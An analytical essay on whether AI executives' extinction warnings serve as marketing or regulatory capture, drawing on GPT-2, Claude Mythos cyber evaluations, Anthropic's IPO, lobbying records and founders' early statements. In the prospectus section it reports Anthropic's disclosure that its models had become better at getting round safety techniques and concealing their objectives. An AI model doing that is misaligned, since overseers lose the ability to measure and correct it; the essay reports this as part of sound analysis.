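Extinction is nevertheless an odd subject for a pitch to investors. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says AI companies promise investors that AI will do workers' jobs, and that employers will fire those workers, keep half their salaries and pay the other half to the AI company. A warning that AI will destroy jobs is therefore almost a sales forecast. When Amodei says that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, an investor can estimate how much employers might pay for that. A warning of extinction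 allows no similar estimate, because extinction would leave no customers. Someone designing a warning to attract capital would do better to predict mass unemployment, so the argument that extinction warnings attract investors is more convincing as an account of a side effect than of a plan.

Alberto Toscano suspects that the warnings work like a protection racket. In his *In These Times* article "The Superintelligence Racket", he borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's description of a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and then charges for protection from it. On this view, the AI industry warns that superintelligence could be disastrous and then asks for money and political support to build it properly. Toscano's accusation could hold even if the warning is true, because a racketeer's threat is usually real.

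He points out that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence of salesmanship, because American law requires a company that sells shares to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue one that hides them. Whether warnings have raised AI companies' valuations or won them favourable rules is a separate question that needs evidence from markets and lobbying.

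### Did they mean to?

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio doesn't dispute this. He thinks the risks can be real and the people who describe them can be alarmed, but their alarm can still help sell the product, "intentional or not". Calo also thought most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were genuinely worried, yet called doomsaying "great marketing".

Seymour also accepts that the warnings are made in good faith, but he traces their use as a sales pitch further back. He cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which describes how Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, kept saying that AI could make humanity extinct. Such fears helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015, years before it had a chatbot to advertise, to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

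Other critics make the stronger claim that companies deliberately use the warnings as marketing. The bluntest is the technology critic Paris Marx, who argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about escaping agents and the end of civilisation bring press coverage and impress potential investors, and that the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. Some on the right are suspicious too. A commentator in The Daily Wire called Coxon's resignation and the coverage of it an "op", meaning a planned operation, but thought people should take the concerns seriously.

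Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the most developed argument about intent. He thinks that when AI executives draw attention to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, they make present harms look small and make their companies look like the only ones who can control their inventions. He contrasts this with how companies usually defend harmful products. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York, worried that scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than dispute the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the standard defence. Experts for Meta and YouTube used it in court in March 2026, arguing that the evidence was too weak to blame those companies' products for addiction. Kayser-Bril adds that even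 the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster.

A warning of extinction might work as marketing for AI, though for hardly any other product, because it suggests that the next model will be very capable without condemning anything already on sale. A cigarette company that warned of the harm would be admitting that its cigarettes were killing its customers, and the fact that a reactor can melt down doesn't make its electricity any better.

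But the contrast with tobacco also supports the opposite conclusion. If companies normally hide catastrophic risks because admitting them invites regulation, an industry that admits them may do so because it believes in them. Kayser-Bril's other evidence is that executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 didn't observe it, but this is weak evidence, since a sincere executive who feared being overtaken might have done the same. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it. He doubts that they agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting.

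The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men who build things nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Journalists then assumed that the people making the technology must know best. If he is right, evidence that executives are sincere does little to rebut the charge of marketing, because the same myth produced their sincerity.

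### What would count as evidence

The best evidence about intent would be private. Historians know a great deal about what cigarette companies believed because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. Messages in which AI executives discussed frightening the public to raise their company's valuation would be similarly damning, as would evidence that they were calmer about the risk in private than in public.

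Insiders have so far reported the opposite. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This fits Marks's remark that senior staff tend to be more worried. Both men could be wrong about their colleagues, but Coxon had left without any vested shares and had little to gain by flattering them.

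Public statements alone are weak evidence of the speaker's motives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people read Hubinger's post either as a terrible communications blunder or as calculated fear marketing shortly before a share offering. The post's wording is consistent with both readings. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament that the "corporate PR stunt" story was "demonstrably false", but allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. An executive can mean a warning and still choose its timing and wording with customers in mind.

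Past behaviour helps rebut the marketing charge only if it came before the speaker had anything to sell. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Musk by pointing out that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anybody accused him of using fear to win the race or increase sales. The date of the accusation matters less than whether Musk already expected to profit from AI when he donated.

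The claim about effect needs different evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A researcher could show one group of business customers a warning about extinction and another group an ordinary product description, then ask both what they would pay. If the warning put customers off or made no difference, that would count against the claim that such warnings sell the product. Researchers could test investors in the same way. Without such a comparison, critics risk treating every reaction as proof of good marketing, taking rising sales as evidence that the warning worked and public anger as evidence that the company was getting attention.

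Outsiders should give executives' warnings much less weight if the executives don't believe them. When a sincere warning happens to help sales, that benefit is a reason to check the warning carefully but not to assume it is false.

### GPT-2, 2019

One test is what happened after a company said a model was too dangerous for general release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. It published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as producing misleading news, impersonating people online and automating spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

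Newspapers reported an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was adding to the hype and that withholding the model made its claims hard to check. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had already built their own version of the model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November, when it reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had found that readers judged the model's writing fairly convincing and that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda. But the feared wave of misuse did not come, at least not from GPT-2, and critics have cited the episode ever since as the classic false alarm.

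OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in early 2019 is a less useful example of marketing than it looks. OpenAI had no commercial product then, so the warning couldn't have sold one. It could have impressed investors, since OpenAI created a profit-making arm that March and received a billion dollars from Microsoft in July, but the timing doesn't show that the warning brought in the money. OpenAI also didn't claim that GPT-2 threatened humanity. The fears about spam and fake news seem to have been premature rather than absurd, because people now use far better models for both.

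### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected security researchers, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. It said the model could find serious security flaws in software and might cause havoc in the wrong hands. This reminded many people of the decision to hold back GPT-2, which Amodei had helped to build before he left to found Anthropic.

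Commentators immediately disagreed about the restriction. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog on the day of the announcement that it "sounds necessary to me", while others suspected a repeat of GPT-2 in 2019. Unlike with GPT-2, a government body with no shares in the company could test the claim about Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute had run the same kinds of hacking test on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

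The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In *capture-the-flag* exercises, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing it completely takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

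The institute noted the limits of this result. Its staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no human defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial system. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

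Quinn, reporting for the technology site DIGIT, concluded from this that "the jury is still out" on the "much-hyped" model. That was fair about well-defended systems, but it gave too little weight to Mythos being the first model to capture the whole network. The other limitation was gone by May, when the institute tested a newer version of Mythos that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

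The institute had also underestimated how fast AI's hacking abilities were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that figure to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both improved substantially faster than that. The GPT-5.5 result makes it harder to dismiss the alarm as a story about one company's product. It also means that Anthropic couldn't keep such abilities out of circulation for long by holding back its own model.

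The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's job was to measure what Mythos could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives. Its results are strong evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger, but they don't count against the view that the warning worked as marketing. A government test that confirms a product's power is better publicity than the company's own claims, so a warning is more likely to work as marketing if it is true.

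Keeping a model off general sale costs money, so Anthropic's decision to do this with Mythos is better evidence of sincerity than a warning alone. But Anthropic might also have expected scarcity to raise demand. Neither GPT-2 nor Mythos is a direct test of warnings about extinction, since in both cases the company feared what people would do with the model.

### Did company leaders exaggerate the pace of progress?

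Critics often treat warnings of extinction within a decade as part of a wider habit of overpromising, because the warnings depend on AI improving very quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked a year and a half of predictions. He found that the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly.

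Some forecasts about AI were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had expected anything like this, and the AI critic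 Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. Eighteen months is three times as long as they predicted, which is a serious error for anyone planning a budget, and predicting too early would help sales. But the researchers' error about mathematics was much larger, and anyone who dismissed the executives as salesmen would have been further from the truth than someone who believed them.

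AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as wrong, including Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the ledger picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also marks each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true.

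These results fit Todd's quite well. Company leaders tend to predict changes too early, but the changes still come sooner than most other people expected. Their forecasts of what AI will be able to do are therefore worth taking seriously, with the dates moved somewhat later. This record doesn't show that they can predict extinction, because a person can predict a model's test scores accurately and still be wrong about whether it will kill anybody.

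## Do the warnings bring AI companies money or favourable rules?

On Monday 14 September 2026, the first day of trading after Amodei called for a slowdown and Musk and Altman agreed with him, investors around the world sold AI shares. The sell-off is evidence against the idea that frightening talk makes the whole industry richer. But most of the shares that fell were in companies that sell chips or had invested in AI, and shares in some of the biggest AI developers rose.

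| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq composite (US, mostly technology) | −0.6% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | −3.3% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| AMD | −4.4% |
| Micron | −5.3% |
| ASML (machines for making chips) | −7.3% |
| SoftBank (a major investor in OpenAI) | −10.7% |
| SpaceX (Musk's company, which includes his AI business) | −2% |
| Amazon, morning | −1.6% |
| Meta, morning | +1.4% |
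| Microsoft, morning | +1.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google), morning | almost +2% |

Most of the closing figures come from Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Those for AMD, Micron and ASML come from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026). The morning prices come from Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

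Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell equipment for data centres far more than the ones that buy it. Microsoft or Google could stop building, keep earning from their existing data centres, and end up with more cash. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Luria also doubted that any slowdown was coming, since no company had announced a halt to training.

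Prices recovered quickly. The Nasdaq rose 0.7 percent over that whole week, and on 21 September it closed at a record high, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). That was 3.6 percent above its close on the day of the sell-off. Chipmakers led the gains, with Intel up 12 percent in a day and AMD up 10 percent, though falling oil prices also helped.

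### What a share price can show

A share price roughly reflects what investors expect a company's future profits to be worth. If the price jumps just after surprising news, and nothing else has happened, economists can use the jump to estimate how much the news is worth to shareholders, but not to judge whether the news is true.

Other things could also have pushed shares down on 14 September. Oil was above $105 a barrel, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Nvidia's shares had already fallen about 5 percent in the four trading days before the essay could affect their price. SoftBank's investors had a separate reason to sell, because Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay SoftBank's chance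 to cash in its stake.

A bigger problem is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. Musk and Hassabis worked for listed companies, SpaceX and Alphabet, but SpaceX's shares fell while Alphabet's rose, and both companies have large businesses besides AI.

Investors were also reacting to a call to slow down, which suggests that somebody will buy fewer chips, whereas a claim that AI could kill everyone may make the product sound powerful. The warnings by Coxon and Hubinger the week before were closer to the kind of statement critics have in mind, and Nvidia's shares fell that week. But investors had already been worrying that AI shares cost too much, so that fall proves little either.

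### The largest share offering in history

Anthropic went ahead with its share offering, which it had planned before September's publicity. It had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, three months before Coxon resigned (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares, according to Anthropic (2026), so nearly all the money went to the company.

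Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, even though US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell 8.5 percent the next day in a wider selloff of AI stocks (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). Even after the first-day rise, the company was worth far less than the $2 trillion people had originally anticipated (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

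Two months of headlines about extinction clearly didn't put investors off. It is much harder to tell whether the headlines attracted them, because Anthropic's growth gave them a simpler reason to buy. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers even that disappointing and attributes the slower growth to models that customers disliked and to strong competition from OpenAI. If he is right, Anthropic's sales depend mostly on how good its models are. But the quarter ended only three weeks after Coxon resigned, so any effect of the September warnings on sales would barely have shown up.

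Funding after earlier warnings is also hard to interpret. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, four months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. But Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI that January, before either of the year's open letters. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while Huang was telling people there was nothing to fear. Investors backed AI companies whether or not their leaders were frightened, so fear can't have been essential to attracting investment.

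OpenAI's decision to wait also counts against the idea that its leaders were frightening people to sell shares. Altman backed a slowdown and announced the delay on the same weekend, when public attention was at its height. He may have had other reasons for the delay, such as nervous investors, but he gave up the chance to turn that attention into money immediately.

### What Anthropic told investors

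A company risks little by warning of extinction in a speech or a blog post, but if a prospectus contains false or misleading material statements, or omits material facts, investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933. They can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares. The State of AI, a small website, pointed out in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company had to describe the risk in a prospectus.

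Anthropic's IPO filing contained 69,800 words on risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The filing's warning of existential risk is weak evidence that Anthropic believes it, because shareholders rarely sue a company for exaggerating a risk.

Some of Anthropic's more technical admissions are better evidence against the charge of marketing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because its models do a growing share of that work. These are specific problems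 with the product it sells, and a company that wanted to sound excitingly dangerous could have warned of human extinction without disclosing them.

If Anthropic used fear to attract investors, it should have played up the danger in its prospectus. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He is only one reader, and a demanding one, but he has no wish to flatter the company. Chakravorti (2026) similarly complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote at length about what could go wrong for shareholders but said little about everyone else.

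Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as having promised investors recursive self-improvement. He describes this as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, investors were attracted by the process that Amodei wants the law to limit. That supports the criticism that Anthropic earns its money from the race it warns about, which is different from the charge that the warnings are marketing.

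Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, and its shares jumped about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is the critics' best market evidence, because this time the company that gave the warning had shares to trade. It also makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity, since delaying the model was less of a sacrifice if it made shareholders richer.

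But this is only the opening price on one morning. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them might have bought the shares regardless of the delay. Others may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or liked the better security. Amodei also couldn't have been sure how investors would react, after what had happened to AI shares in September. Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did, so the announcement went a little further than investors had reason to expect.

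### Baptists and bootleggers

A company could also profit from fear through the law. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the rules that govern them and benefit from those rules. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company while costing each customer a few dollars, so the companies lobby hard for it and few customers notice. This kind of regulatory capture doesn't require bribery or even dishonesty.

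Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such rules tend to pass when they have two kinds of supporter. His example was the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers gained without having to say anything in public.

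The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast worried researchers as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, who would make more money if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source AI (models that anybody can download and modify). Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he had an interest too.

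The comparison is useful because it holds even if the Baptists were right that closing the shops would reduce drunkenness. It also suggests a test, since a bootlegger would support rules that cost smaller competitors more than they cost him, and fight rules that mainly cost him.

### The accusation in 2023 and 2025

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He thought lobbyists were using this fear to argue for burdensome licences. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

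Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this hardly fitted a conspiracy of big technology companies. His answer supports his own sincerity, but companies can still profit from sincere warnings. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had written, and that governments needed to start discussing superintelligence well before it became dangerous. LeCun's employer gave its best models away, so it had more to lose from a licensing system than the companies he accused.

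They were objecting to a real proposal. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models, though he wanted to exempt small companies and open-source developers. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licences to keep out competitors, it dropped the plan just as it was becoming rich enough to benefit from it.

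David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, revived the accusation in October 2025, this time against Anthropic alone. He wrote that it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. A week later Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

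### What the companies did about actual laws

Four sets of rules give a record of what the companies wanted when it mattered.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Developers can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophe, and would have let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its milder successor, SB 53, became law a year later and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar.

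By early December 2026, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law, so the last row of the table shows only what the companies have asked for or agreed to.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
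|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Signed the code | Lobbied to soften the act; signed the code | Lobbied to soften the act; signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Asked for changes, got many of them, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Did not endorse; wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count instead | Did not endorse | Called it a positive step |
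| RAISE Act | Criticised an early version; welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final one | Did not endorse | An industry alliance it co-founded opposed it |
| Federal rules, late 2026 | Wants mandatory tests and a power to block models; signed the voluntary White House accord | Wants government help with coordination; signed the accord | Hassabis backs the direction of Amodei's plan; signed the accord | Signed the accord |

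OpenAI's lobbying is the hardest to reconcile with its leaders' public statements. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The next year it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government, not California, should regulate such risks. There can be good reasons to prefer one national law, but Congress wasn't about to pass one, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no binding rule.

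Anthropic's record is better, though not faultless. It sought changes to SB 1047 that included removing the state's power to sue before any harm had happened, which made the bill weaker as well as more precise. It backed SB 53 only after California had dropped most of what companies disliked about the earlier bill. Much of SB 53 also requires what Anthropic was already doing, so it had little to change, while a less careful rival would have had to change more. This gives Anthropic an advantage, but because it is more careful than its competitors rather than because it is bigger.

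The size thresholds count heavily against Sacks's version of the charge. The main duties in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic took in that much every three days at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model is far below that threshold. The charge would be stronger against licensing, or against a rule that held the original developer of an open-source model responsible for what other people did with it. Meta made roughly that objection to SB 1047.

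The law that Amodei wants now is far more demanding. Besides requiring outside tests, it would mean "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety had improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Some of this could protect the leading companies, because newcomers would need approval that the leaders had already learned how to get. But the proposed waiting period would bind whichever company had just advanced the frontier and give everybody behind it 60 to 90 days to catch up. A company in Anthropic's position that sought only commercial advantage would ask for the tests without the waiting period.

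### Lobbying and election money

Companies' political spending is better evidence of what they want than their statements, because it costs them money. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, Google more than $10 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and much of Meta's and Google's spending has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

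Election money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light national regulation, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as a private individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules.

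These sums date from before most of the 2026 campaign. At that point, investors and companies had committed several times as much to preventing strict rules as Anthropic had to winning them. If frightening the public reliably led to profitable regulation, more of the industry would presumably be paying for it, but most of the industry behaves as though regulation would cost it money.

### Is a joint slowdown an illegal agreement?

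Companies might want a slowdown because the slowdown itself could be profitable. Luria's point about data centres applies here. If every developer spent less on the next model and kept charging for the current one, they could all make more money, just as oil producers can by agreeing to pump less. In the economic models of the race, companies that slow down together can also all be better off.

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, even if they have a good motive. But the subscribers would need to show that there was an agreement. Executives who separately say that a rival is right haven't necessarily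 made one, and asking the government for a law is generally protected.

Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The request for a waiver could come from honest concern or from a wish to limit competition. Secret cartels don't usually ask for permission, and a waiver would bring the talks to the government's attention. Still, officials who granted one would have to make sure the companies discussed only safety and the pace of development, not prices. Including outside evaluators in the slowdown would also matter, because they would give the public something in return for slower progress.

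### Which companies does the charge fit?

Anthropic's warnings may have won it money, but this is unproven. It sold shares on excellent terms while its staff were warning of extinction, and the jump in November suggests that investors don't mind its caution. But it described the danger in milder terms when it addressed investors directly. The claim that warnings won it favourable rules has some support, since Anthropic helped to shape the laws it backed and could easily comply with them. There is almost no support for the claim that those laws were meant to crush start-ups.

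*OpenAI* fits the charge best, though not the version that Ng and LeCun made. Its leaders warned of extinction and asked for regulation in general, then opposed or tried to soften several of the rules that legislators wrote. That could have brought it a reputation for responsibility while giving up little. Its behaviour since the attack on Hugging Face has been more consistent with the warnings. Its lobbying on the three federal proposals will be better evidence of its sincerity than Altman's posts.

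*Google* has behaved much like OpenAI on legislation, but it has warned about the danger less. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement, but the company mostly presented AI as useful and opposed strict rules. Google was also already very profitable, so it had little need to raise money by warning of catastrophe.

The charge that the warnings are marketing hardly applies to Meta, whose leaders have mostly dismissed the danger. Meta has lobbied against strict rules and gained from the argument that other people's warnings are a ploy. If a financial interest is a reason to distrust those who say AI could be catastrophic, it is an equally good reason to distrust Meta, which saves money when people don't believe the warnings.

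## Is the worry confined to people with something to sell?

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest rebuttal of the marketing charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He claims that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, and that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. Both would be unlikely if AI companies had invented the fear of extinction to promote themselves. He also argues that a plot to profit from fear would be "incredibly dumb".

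Alexander has a side in this argument, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race between American and Chinese developers can end in human extinction. He goes too far in calling every version of the charge "clearly false". Critics such as Serazio and Calo accept that many of the speakers are sincere and say only that their fear helps to sell AI. It also isn't obvious that marketing AI this way would be dumb, because Anthropic raised $81 billion after two months of headlines about extinction. Alexander's claims about timing and about outsiders are easier to check.

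### Before there was a company to promote

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and three other people met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky was the best-known person warning about those dangers. The institute's summary (MIRI 2014) lists Amodei as a post-doc in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI was founded two years after the meeting, and Anthropic seven years after it.

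Alexander says this was when Amodei started discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. But at the start of the transcript that MIRI published, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains that he, Amodei and a graduate student named Jacob Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. So Amodei came partly as a critic. He took the subject seriously enough to spend an afternoon on it when it had nothing to do with his job. But we can't tell from a debate about a nonprofit's strategy how likely he thought a catastrophe was, so "the exact same warnings" is too strong a description of what he said in 2013.

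In July 2017 Amodei told the careers podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety at OpenAI, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no commercial product. Alexander quotes him hoping that AI organisations could learn to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which they neglected safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* makes nearly the same argument nine years later.

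Amodei also hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman would presumably have liked the plan better if he had thought that warning of a catastrophic race would help raise money.

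Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A month later he asked governments to regulate it. OpenAI did not launch until that December, but Altman already ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He told a conference in June that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, and gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015. His main commercial interest in AI was then Tesla's driver-assistance software, and talk of extinction was unlikely to help sell it.

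Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In September 2017 Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could let him become the dictator. In these emails, at least, the founders talked about danger in private much as they did in public.

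But a private email can still be a sales pitch. Altman wanted Musk's support for a new laboratory, and Musk was well known to fear AI. In his complaint, Musk accuses Altman of exploiting that fear to court him, though Musk was trying to win a lawsuit. In notes from 2017 disclosed in the same case, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. The lawyers were arguing about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so they had no particular reason to look for messages about using fear as advertising.

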